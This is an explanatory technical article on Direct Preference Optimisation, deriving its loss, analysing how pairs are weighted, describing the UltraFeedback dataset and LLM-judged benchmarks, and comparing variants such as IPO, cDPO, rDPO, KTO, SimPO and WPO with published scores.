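# Direct Preference Optimisation and its variants: what data filtering changes about alignment results

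## How DPO works and how its results are scored

Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs. Each pair is a prompt with two responses, one marked chosen (preferred) and one marked rejected. DPO makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one, and it requires only a loss function that ordinary machine-learning software can minimise. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which was used to train ChatGPT.

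Dozens of later papers try to improve on DPO. Most change the loss function, and the resulting methods are called variants. Others keep the loss and train on a chosen subset of the preference pairs, which is called filtering or data selection. Some researchers discard the same pairs that others want to keep. Papers of both kinds mostly report success as a win rate, the share of test prompts on which a judge (usually another language model) prefers the trained model's response to a fixed opponent's. To tell whether a higher win rate means a better-aligned model, such as a more honest or safer one, one needs to know something about what the loss does to each pair and what the scores measure.

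### The older route: a reward model and reinforcement learning

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its probability for a whole response is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in that response. Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$.

After its first training on web text, a model mostly just continues the text it is given. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a model that follows the question "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model on example prompts with good responses until it answers the question instead.

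SFT needs somebody to write those good responses. Comparing two existing responses is often easier, and RLHF takes advantage of that. The SFT model produces two responses to each prompt, annotators mark the one they prefer, and the developers train a second network, the reward model, to give every response a numerical score $r(x,y)$ that accounts for the annotators' choices. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

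$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 for $y_1$ gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. DPO relies on the fact that this probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding 100 to both, for example, leaves it unchanged.

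Developers fit the reward model by searching for the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. This means minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ over the pairs, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ is the rejected one.

Then comes the reinforcement learning. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, usually Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), shifts the policy towards high-scoring text. The trouble is that the reward model is reliable only on text that resembles its training data, and a policy under strong pressure to raise its score drifts into text where the score means little. So developers subtract a penalty for moving:

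$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, normally a frozen copy of the SFT model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses that the policy produces. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. The coefficient β (beta) sets how heavily this divergence is penalised, so a large β keeps the policy close to the reference.

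This works, but developers have to train and store several networks, generate new text throughout training, and manage an optimisation process that Rafailov and colleagues call complex and often unstable.

### Deriving the DPO loss

The penalised objective has an exact solution, which earlier papers had already derived. What Rafailov and colleagues added was a way to use it.

Fix one prompt $x$. Written out in full, the objective is the average of $r(x,y) - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses from π. Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation, and a little rearranging puts everything inside one logarithm:

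$$\min_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

This is almost a KL divergence between π and whatever stands in the denominator. The obstacle is that the denominator, summed over all responses, does not come to 1, so it isn't a probability distribution. Dividing by the sum repairs that:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

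The quantity to minimise is now $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$. The first is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

The best policy multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Suppose only two responses exist, the reference policy gives each of them 50%, and their rewards are 1 and 0. The best policy then gives the better response 73% when β = 1, 88% when β = 0.5, and more than 99.99% when β = 0.1.

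As a recipe the formula is useless, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every response the model could conceivably write. DPO runs the formula backwards instead. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Now put this expression into the Bradley–Terry model. The model uses only the difference between two rewards, both responses answer the same prompt, and so $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears in each reward and cancels. What remains is the probability of an annotator's choice in terms of policies alone, with no reward model in it and nothing that a computer can't evaluate. Replace $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and ask once more for the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. The result is the DPO loss:

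$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_c) - \hat r(x,y_r)\big)\Big], \qquad \hat r(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The average is over the preference pairs. The implicit reward $\hat r$ of a response is β times the log of the ratio of the policy's probability for that response to the reference policy's. The implicit margin $m$ is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and the loss on a single pair is $-\log \sigma(m)$.

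Rafailov and colleagues prove that rewards of this form can express everything an ordinary reward model can. Two reward functions that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt predict the same choices and lead to the same best policy. If the reference policy gives every response some probability, every family of such functions contains exactly one member of the DPO form.

The proof concerns an exact optimum, though, and it assumes that the Bradley–Terry model describes the annotators' preferences. A real training run uses a finite list of pairs, and the loss has no term for any response outside that list. Unlike reinforcement learning, plain DPO never generates and scores new responses during training.

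The loss takes a few lines of code. For each pair, a program needs four log-probabilities, those of the two responses under the policy and under the reference policy. Since the reference policy never changes, developers can compute its log-probabilities once and store them. Lambert estimates that this halves peak memory use. Rafailov and colleagues set β to 0.1 by default and to 0.5 for one task.

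### Which pairs pull hardest

Training follows the gradient of the loss, the direction in which a small change of the parameters changes the loss fastest. The derivative of $\log \sigma(m)$ with respect to $m$ is $1 - \sigma(m)$, which equals $\sigma(-m)$. The reference policy is frozen and contributes nothing. That leaves:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(-m)\, \nabla_\theta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}\right]$$

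(An appendix to the original paper swaps chosen and rejected partway through this derivation. The version in its main text, which agrees with the one here, is right.)

The term with the fraction pushes the chosen response up and the rejected response down. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ in front of it is a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly each pair pushes. Lambert labels this weight "how wrong" in *Lecture 6* of an accompanying course. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing it from the method could make the model's text degenerate.

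For example, suppose β = 0.1 and training has already moved the policy's log-ratio (the log of the ratio of its probability to the reference policy's) to +2 for the chosen response and −3 for the rejected one. The chosen response is now about seven times as likely as under the reference policy, and the rejected one is about a twentieth as likely. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, so the margin is 0.5, the loss is about 0.47 and the weight is about 0.38. The table compares this pair with some others.

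| Log-ratio, chosen | Log-ratio, rejected | Implicit margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| −1 | −6 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| +10 | −10 | 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| −10 | +10 | −2 | 2.13 | 0.88 |

The third row has the same loss as the second, because the loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios, yet its chosen response has become less likely, falling to 37% of its original probability. Lambert shows this in practice with a DPO run on a small model, Olmo 1B, in which the margin widens while the probability of the chosen responses can still fall. When the chosen and rejected responses both lose probability, other responses gain it, and these may be responses that don't appear in the data, including harmful ones.

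The last two rows matter most for filtering. A pair with a margin of −2 has a weight of about 0.88, more than seven times that of a pair with a margin of +2. Other things being equal, pairs that the model ranks opposite to their labels therefore affect training most, while pairs it has already learned have little effect.

"Wrongly" has a narrow sense here. The implicit margin compares the policy with the reference policy, so a negative margin means that training has so far moved probability towards the rejected response. The policy can easily still give the chosen response a higher probability, just as it can favour the rejected response when the margin is positive. If the reference policy favours the rejected response by 20 units of log-probability, which is not unusual for texts hundreds of tokens long, the 5-unit change in the table's second row reduces that gap to 15. The margin is then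 positive, although the policy still gives the rejected response more than three million times the probability of the chosen one.

When training begins, the policy and the reference policy are the same model, so every margin is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. Sorting pairs by difficulty before training therefore requires a ranking from another source, such as a scoring model, which is trained or borrowed only to rate the pairs.

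A preference pair can have a large weight in DPO for several reasons. The policy may have a bad habit that the pair would correct, in which case the pair is among the most useful in the dataset. The annotator may have marked the worse response as chosen, in which case DPO trains the policy hardest on a pair it should not use. Or the pair may depend on a distinction that the model is too weak to learn. The weight alone does not distinguish these cases. Most of the dispute over filtering is about which case is most common, and therefore whether researchers should seek out high-weight pairs or delete them.

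### The 2023 experiments and what came after

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the first, GPT-2-large had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, so the researchers could measure exactly how much reward each method achieved at a given KL divergence from the reference policy. Across 22 training runs, DPO had the best trade-off between the two, even compared with PPO that had direct access to the classifier.

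The second task was summarising Reddit posts. With GPT-4 judging the outputs against human-written summaries, DPO won about 61% of comparisons and PPO 57%, each at its best sampling temperature (the setting that controls randomness in generation). When the same two models summarised news articles, which neither had trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons against the articles' own summaries and PPO 26%. In the third task, dialogue, DPO was the only computationally efficient method to improve on the chosen responses in the test data. The researchers couldn't get a publicly available PPO model to beat the base model it was trained from, so their stand-in for reinforcement learning was to generate 128 responses and keep the one that a reward model scored highest. DPO roughly matched this method.

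The DPO paper also compared GPT-4's judgements with those of human raters, who preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 54% of the time when its instructions mentioned conciseness and 47% when they did not, so the wording of the instructions changed which method scored higher.

This evidence is modest by later standards, and adoption took a while. According to Lambert, people needed until the autumn of 2023 to find workable data and settings, in particular surprisingly low learning rates. Zephyr, an open chat model, then showed that DPO could work well, and Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B followed with DPO or a variant of it. Open models such as Olmo 3, from November 2025, still use it. Several comparisons put reinforcement learning slightly ahead, and Lambert, who was the first author of the Tülu 3 report, calls DPO a path to a solid model but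 not to the best one. He writes in the same textbook that the choice among DPO-like algorithms matters far less than the starting model and the data.

### UltraFeedback and on-policy data

Most of the studies that followed took their data from *UltraFeedback*. To build this dataset, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) gathered 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. For each prompt, they chose four models at random from a pool of 17 and collected a response from each. The pool ranged from GPT-4 and Google's Bard to small open models such as Alpaca-7B. GPT-4 then rated the 255,864 responses from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and gave a reason for each rating. It rated the four responses to a prompt together to keep the ratings consistent. GPT-4 sometimes rated its own responses, and no human annotators took part in the rating.

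DPO trains on pairs of responses, but UltraFeedback has four responses per prompt. The usual way to convert them comes from the Zephyr project. As *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes it, the response with GPT-4's highest score becomes the chosen one, and the rejected one is picked at random from the other three. A standard UltraFeedback training set therefore includes both pairs that are nearly tied and pairs in which one response is far better, which is one reason it is well suited to experiments on filtering. The same paper points out that training on this data is a kind of distillation, in which a smaller model learns from stronger models' text and GPT-4's grades, without human feedback.

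The responses also usually don't come from the model being trained. Preference pairs are on-policy when that model, or a recent version of it, generated the responses. UltraFeedback as published is off-policy for almost any model a researcher would now train on it. This matters because the DPO loss moves probability between the particular responses in the data. If the model would hardly ever write anything like them, training affects what it does write only indirectly.

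In *SimPO*, which introduced a popular variant of DPO, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) set up both situations, and many later studies copied the arrangement. In the "Base" set-up, they train a raw model with SFT on a separate dataset, then run preference training on unmodified UltraFeedback. In the "Instruct" set-up, they start with a finished chat model, keep only UltraFeedback's prompts, and have the model write five new responses to each. A small ranking model picks the best response as chosen and the worst as rejected. This is close to on-policy but not fully, because the model writes the responses before training and doesn't regenerate them as the policy changes.

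Whether preference data are on-policy depends on which model is being trained. In *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization*, Li and Xu (2026) use UltraFeedback prompts with responses generated by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They train both that model and Mistral-7B-Instruct on these pairs, which are off-policy for Mistral. They note the mismatch and report the Mistral results for reference only.

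### AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench

Three benchmarks recur in this literature. All of them use a language model as the judge. Two produce win rates and so need a reference baseline, the model whose responses the trained model's responses compete with. (It has nothing to do with the reference policy inside the DPO loss.)

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions of the kind that people type into a chatbot. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. The trained model and the baseline, a version of GPT-4 Turbo from late 2023, both respond to each instruction. The judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, receives the two responses in random order and returns a probability that the trained model's is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities times 100, so a model compared with itself scores 50.

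Such judges favour longer responses, so most papers also report a length-controlled win rate. Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from which model wrote the response, how much its length differs from the baseline's, and how hard the instruction is. They then set the length difference to zero and average the predictions to estimate what the win rate would have been if both models had written equally long responses. Across 38 models, this correction raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. Chatbot Arena is a website where members of the public put questions to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer.

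Arena-Hard draws its prompts from that same website. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, sorted 200,000 user prompts into about 4,000 topics and had GPT-4 Turbo check each prompt for seven qualities, including specificity, complexity and the need for problem-solving. They then took 500 prompts, most of them technical, from the higher-scoring topics. The baseline is GPT-4-0314, the original GPT-4 from March 2023. The judge writes its own solution before grading its preference on a five-point scale. It judges each prompt twice, with the order of the responses swapped, and a Bradley–Terry model, the same formula as in DPO, turns the 1,000 judgments into a score. The standard version does not correct for length.

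Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) introduced MT-Bench, an older benchmark, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wrote 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, coding and mathematics, and gave every question a follow-up. A typical question asks for a travel blog post, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with A. In DPO papers, the judge scores each answer from 1 to 10 without comparing it to another answer, so there is no win rate. Researchers also usually cite this paper to justify using a language model as a judge, because GPT-4 agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another.

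Meng, Xia and Chen report the following scores before and after ordinary DPO. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled, and GPT-4 assigned the MT-Bench scores.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, SFT → DPO | Arena-Hard, SFT → DPO | MT-Bench, SFT → DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, Base | 8.4 → 15.1 | 1.3 → 10.4 | 6.3 → 7.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, Base | 6.2 → 18.2 | 3.3 → 15.9 | 6.6 → 7.7 |
| Mistral-7B, Instruct | 17.1 → 26.8 | 12.6 → 16.3 | 7.5 → 7.6 |
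| Llama-3-8B, Instruct | 26.0 → 40.3 | 22.3 → 32.6 | 8.1 → 8.0 |

Every win rate in the table is below 50%, so even after DPO these models lose most of their comparisons to a 2023 version of GPT-4. The choice of starting model changes the AlpacaEval 2 score about as much as DPO does. DPO barely changes the MT-Bench score when the starting model is already a finished chat model. Li, Chiang and colleagues tested how well each benchmark separates models, using 20 leading models. The 95% confidence intervals did not overlap for 87% of model pairs on Arena-Hard, 83% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and only 23% on MT-Bench. A gap of one or two points on any of these benchmarks can be sampling error.

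Papers that report results on the same benchmark do not always score them the same way. *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (2025) uses AlpacaEval 2's instructions but replaces both the reference baseline and the judge with versions of GPT-4o. Li and Xu keep the baseline but, because of limited time and a limited token quota, use Llama-3.3-70B as the judge in part of their work. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with no further training, has a length-controlled win rate of 26.0 when GPT-4 Turbo is the judge and 45.8 when Llama-3.3-70B is. This 19.8-point difference is larger than the gain from DPO in the table above, so scores from papers with different judges are not comparable.

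Even within Li and Xu's paper, the ranking of the methods depends on the judge. They compare SimPO with their own variant, which rewards a particular pattern in how information is spread across a text. SimPO leads by 51.9 to 49.0 with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and trails by 60.8 to 63.2 with Llama. Both gaps are close to the variation of about 2.5 points they observed in their own training and scoring.

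## Changing the objective: the main variants of DPO

Most attempts to improve DPO start from the view that its loss is faulty, and there are strong reasons to think so. The faults follow from the formula, so they affect every preference pair, and selecting different pairs cannot remove them. The loss on a pair keeps falling as the margin widens, however wide it already is. The loss also does not account for wrong labels. It depends only on the gap between two log-ratios, so it can fall even while the chosen response becomes less likely. The loss is also easy to change, since a new one takes a few lines of code and usually needs no new annotations.

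The implicit reward also doesn't match how the model generates text, which depends on the policy's own probabilities and not on the reference policy. Meng, Xia and Chen looked at the UltraFeedback training pairs that a DPO-trained model ranked correctly by implicit reward. In almost half of them, the model still gave the rejected response the higher average log-probability per token.

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proves that the two methods optimise different objectives when RLHF's best policy does not give the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. By the formula for the best policy, this happens when the reference policy's log-probability for the rejected response exceeds that for the chosen response by more than the reward difference divided by β. For example, with β at 0.1, a reward lead of 1 for the chosen response can offset a log-probability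 gap of up to 10, so it is not enough if the gap is 20.

### Preferences that look certain: IPO

Suppose annotators always prefer response A to response B. In the Bradley–Terry model, a preference of 100% requires an infinite reward difference, so the best policy gives B a probability of zero, however strong the KL penalty (set by β). Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that this can happen even when annotators are not unanimous. If 80% of people would prefer A but the dataset records only one or two judgements, those judgements can easily all favour A.

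RLHF has the same weakness in theory. Azar and colleagues argue that in practice the reward model underfits, which keeps its scores finite and unintentionally keeps the policy near the reference policy. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks that protection.

Their remedy comes from a more general objective, which maximises the average of some function $\Psi$ of the preference probability, minus the usual KL penalty. When the Bradley–Terry model holds, DPO corresponds to $\Psi(q) = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$, which rises without limit as $q$ approaches 1. On that scale, an improvement from 99% to 99.9% counts more than five times as much as one from 50% to 60%. Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO) uses $\Psi(q) = q$ instead, so the second improvement counts about eleven times as much as the first. To write the resulting loss, let $h$ be the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected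 one's, so that DPO's implicit margin is $m = \beta h$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

In IPO, τ plays the role that β plays in DPO. The gradient is proportional to the distance between $h$ and its target, $1/(2\tau)$, and it changes sign once $h$ passes the target. With τ at 0.1, the target is 5. If a pair has log-ratios of +2 for the chosen response and −3 for the rejected one, $h$ is also 5, so the IPO gradient is zero. DPO with β at 0.1 still gives this pair a weight of 0.38 and keeps widening the gap.

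The evidence in the original IPO paper comes from toy problems. One had three possible responses and three recorded preferences: A over B, B over C, and A over C. DPO drove the probability of A to 1 at every strength of regularisation, while IPO stayed near the reference policy when regularisation was strong. Azar and colleagues trained no language models and left that to future work.

IPO also has some of DPO's other faults. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) observes that IPO controls the ratio between the two responses' probabilities but not either probability alone. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a pair can reach zero IPO loss while the rejected response is still more probable than the preferred one, which happens whenever the reference policy favours the rejected response by more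 than the target.

### Wrong labels: cDPO and rDPO

*ROPO* (2024) proposes a noise-tolerant method. It cites studies that found 20–40% of preference labels to be wrong or ambiguous, whether humans or language models wrote them, and a result in which 10% more noise cut DPO's win rate by as much as 30%.

Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, assumes that a fraction ε of the labels point the wrong way. Its loss is a weighted average of the DPO loss on the pair as labelled and the DPO loss on the pair with its labels swapped:

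$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cDPO}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)$$

For a single pair, the plain DPO loss falls towards zero as the policy's implied preference for the chosen response, $\sigma(m)$, approaches 100%, which no finite margin achieves. With an assumed error rate of 10%, the cDPO loss is lowest when that preference is 90%, which corresponds to a margin of $\log(0.9/0.1)$, or about 2.2. If β is 0.1, the log-ratio gap at that point is about 22. Beyond it the loss rises again, so training reduces the gap.

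In the gradient, DPO weights each pair by $\sigma(-m)$ and cDPO weights it by $\sigma(-m) - \varepsilon$, so with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, cDPO subtracts 0.1 from the weight of every pair.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, object that this biases the loss. They designed robust DPO (rDPO) so that its average over random label errors equals the DPO loss on the correct labels:

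$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rDPO}} = \frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The numerator of the robust DPO loss differs from cDPO's by only one sign, but it raises the gradient weight on each comparison, whereas cDPO lowers it. The weight becomes $\sigma(-m) + \varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which for a 10% error rate means adding 0.125. At that rate, one in ten copies of a comparison has its labels swapped and pushes the model the wrong way, so the correct copies must push harder to compensate.

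| Implicit margin | DPO weight | cDPO weight, ε = 0.1 | rDPO weight, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 1.01 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| 2.2 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.02 | −0.08 | 0.14 |

Neither cDPO nor rDPO identifies the wrong labels. A mislabelled pair to which the policy gives a margin of −2 keeps most of its weight under cDPO and gains some under rDPO. rDPO's correction works on average over many noisy copies of a comparison, but a typical dataset contains each pair once. On a single pair, the weight never drops below 0.125 and the loss has no minimum, so the overfitting that IPO was meant to prevent gets worse.

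Chowdhury and colleagues prove that label errors increase the bound on rDPO's estimation error by a factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, where ε is the error rate. The factor is 1.25 at a 10% error rate and 5 at 40%. The proof covers a simplified class of policies and assumes that all pairs have the same known error rate, but in practice developers have to tune ε. rDPO outperformed DPO and cDPO when the researchers randomly flipped labels in a film-review task and in Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. Real annotators, though, presumably make more mistakes on close calls than on obvious ones, so Xu, Ye and colleagues, in *When Human Preferences Flip*, let the probability of an error vary from pair to pair.

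### Learning without pairs: KTO

Many products collect a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on single responses, which DPO can't use. Kahneman–Tversky Optimisation, introduced in *KTO* (2024), can. It borrows from prospect theory, the psychologists' account of how people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, with less and less sensitivity further out. With $\hat r$ as the implicit reward, the loss on a single response is:

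$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \begin{cases} -\lambda_{+}\,\sigma(\hat r - z) & \text{if the response is desirable} \\ -\lambda_{-}\,\sigma(z - \hat r) & \text{if it is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

The reference point $z$ is β times an estimate of how far the policy has moved from the reference policy overall, and the two λ settings balance good examples against bad ones. (The *SimPO* paper's list of formulas has a plus sign on the term for rejected responses. Minimising that version would make them more likely.)

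KTO's gradient weights examples differently from DPO's, which matters for filtering. DPO's weight rises towards 1 as the model's preferences conflict more strongly with a label. KTO's weight is proportional to the slope of the logistic curve, which peaks at 0.25 where $\hat r = z$ and falls to 0.10 when $\hat r$ and $z$ are 2 apart and 0.02 when they are 4 apart. Responses that the policy already handles well therefore have little influence, as do those whose rewards conflict strongly with their labels. The low weight on this second group helps if the labels are wrong, but hurts if they mark bad behaviour that the model needs to unlearn.

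*KTO* reports that its method matched or beat pair-based methods in its experiments, despite using a less informative signal. The paper also concludes that no single loss is best everywhere, because each makes assumptions that suit some settings better than others.

### Response length and the reference policy: R-DPO, ORPO and SimPO

Annotators and judges often favour longer responses, and DPO can learn the length along with the quality. R-DPO adds the difference in length, measured in tokens, to the margin:

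$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(m + \alpha(|y_c| - |y_r|)\big)$$

If α is 0.01, a pair whose chosen response is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one starts training with a weight of 0.27 instead of 0.5, while a pair whose chosen response is 100 tokens shorter starts at 0.73. Pairs with a shorter chosen response therefore count for more.

ORPO discards the reference policy. It uses $p_\theta(y \mid x)$, the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities, and compares the odds $p/(1-p)$ of the two responses:

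$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = -\log p_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{1-p_\theta(y_c \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{1-p_\theta(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

The first term is ordinary SFT on the chosen response. It raises that response's probability regardless of what happens to the rejected one, and it lets developers run SFT and preference training as a single stage. The related method CPO also pairs an SFT term with a DPO-like comparison that has no reference policy.

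SimPO drops the reference policy too, and its reward is the average log-probability per token, the quantity that Meng, Xia and Chen found DPO to leave in the wrong order:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

The setting γ is a target margin. With β at 2 and γ at 1, a pair keeps a weight above 0.5 until the chosen response leads by 0.5 units of log-probability per token. Its tokens are then on average about 1.65 times as probable as those of the rejected response. Dividing by length also shrinks the gradient from each token of a long response, so long texts do not dominate an update.

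Removing the division by length from SimPO cut the length-controlled win rate of Mistral-7B in the Base set-up from 21.5% to 11.9%, below that of ordinary DPO, and the model wrote long, repetitive text. Setting γ to zero instead cut the win rate to 16.8%. Raising γ steadily improved how accurately the model ranked held-out preference pairs, but the win rate rose and then fell, so a model can evidently fit preference data better while writing worse responses.

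SimPO ran about 20% faster than a standard DPO implementation and used about 10% less memory. The trade-off is that nothing in the loss keeps the policy near its starting point. Meng, Xia and Chen report that small learning rates and varied data kept the divergence modest, but they acknowledge that a SimPO model could in principle reach a low loss and still degenerate.

### Text the model would not write: WPO

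UltraFeedback is off-policy for almost any model trained on it, a weakness that Weighted Preference Optimisation (WPO) tries to offset. It keeps DPO's comparison and multiplies the loss on each pair by two weights:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{WPO}} = -\,w(x,y_c)\,w(x,y_r)\,\log\sigma(m)$$

In its simplest form, $w$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the current policy gives to a response's tokens. The full version also adjusts for how spread out the policy's predictions are at each token. Training treats the weights as constants, so the policy can't lower its loss by shrinking them. If the typical token probability is 0.7 in both responses, the combined weight is 0.49, and if it is 0.4 in both, the weight is 0.16. A pair of responses that the model might plausibly have written therefore counts about three times as much as one it would hardly ever write. The aim is to make off-policy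 data behave more like on-policy data without generating new responses.

### When the chosen response loses probability: DPOP

*C2-DPO* (2025) starts from the observation that losses of the DPO type allow the probabilities of both responses to fall, even to zero. DPO-Positive (DPOP) penalises this directly. Write $a_c$ for the log-ratio of the chosen response, which is negative when that response has become less likely than it was under the reference policy:

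$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPOP}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big(h - \lambda\max(0,\,-a_c)\big)\Big)$$

When $a_c$ is positive, the DPOP loss is the same as DPO's. When it is negative, the penalty reduces the margin and multiplies the upward push on the chosen response by $1+\lambda$. With β at 0.1, DPO gives a weight of 0.38 both to a pair with log-ratios of +2 (chosen) and −3 (rejected) and to a pair with −1 and −6. With λ at 5, DPOP leaves the first pair's weight unchanged and raises the second's to 0.5, and on the second pair it pushes the chosen response up six times as hard as it pushes the rejected one down. Cal-DPO addresses the same problem by tying each implicit reward to a fixed target, positive for the chosen response and negative for the rejected one.

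### Scores under one protocol

The SimPO paper compared many of these losses using the same training and scoring setup, with each method's settings tuned separately. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reproduces its results for models trained on unmodified UltraFeedback and adds WPO and label smoothing. Label smoothing is another name for cDPO, used here with an assumed error rate of 40%. RRHF and SLiC-HF are older ranking losses that don't use a reference policy. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled.

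| Method | Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 8.4 | 1.3 | 6.2 | 3.3 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 10.4 | 18.2 | 15.9 |
| DPO with label smoothing | 15.2 | 10.2 | 17.7 | 15.7 |
| RRHF | 11.6 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 6.3 |
| SLiC-HF | 10.9 | 7.3 | 12.3 | 6.0 |
| IPO | 11.8 | 7.5 | 14.4 | 17.8 |
| CPO | 9.8 | 6.9 | 10.8 | 5.8 |
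| KTO | 13.1 | 5.6 | 14.2 | 12.5 |
| ORPO | 14.7 | 7.0 | 12.2 | 10.8 |
| R-DPO | 17.4 | 8.0 | 17.6 | 17.2 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 16.6 | 22.0 | 23.4 |
| WPO | 24.4 | 16.7 | 23.1 | 23.1 |

On Llama-3-8B, only SimPO and WPO beat ordinary DPO on AlpacaEval 2. On Mistral-7B, R-DPO also beats it, and label smoothing matches it. Meng, Xia and Chen themselves say that many variants show no advantage over DPO.

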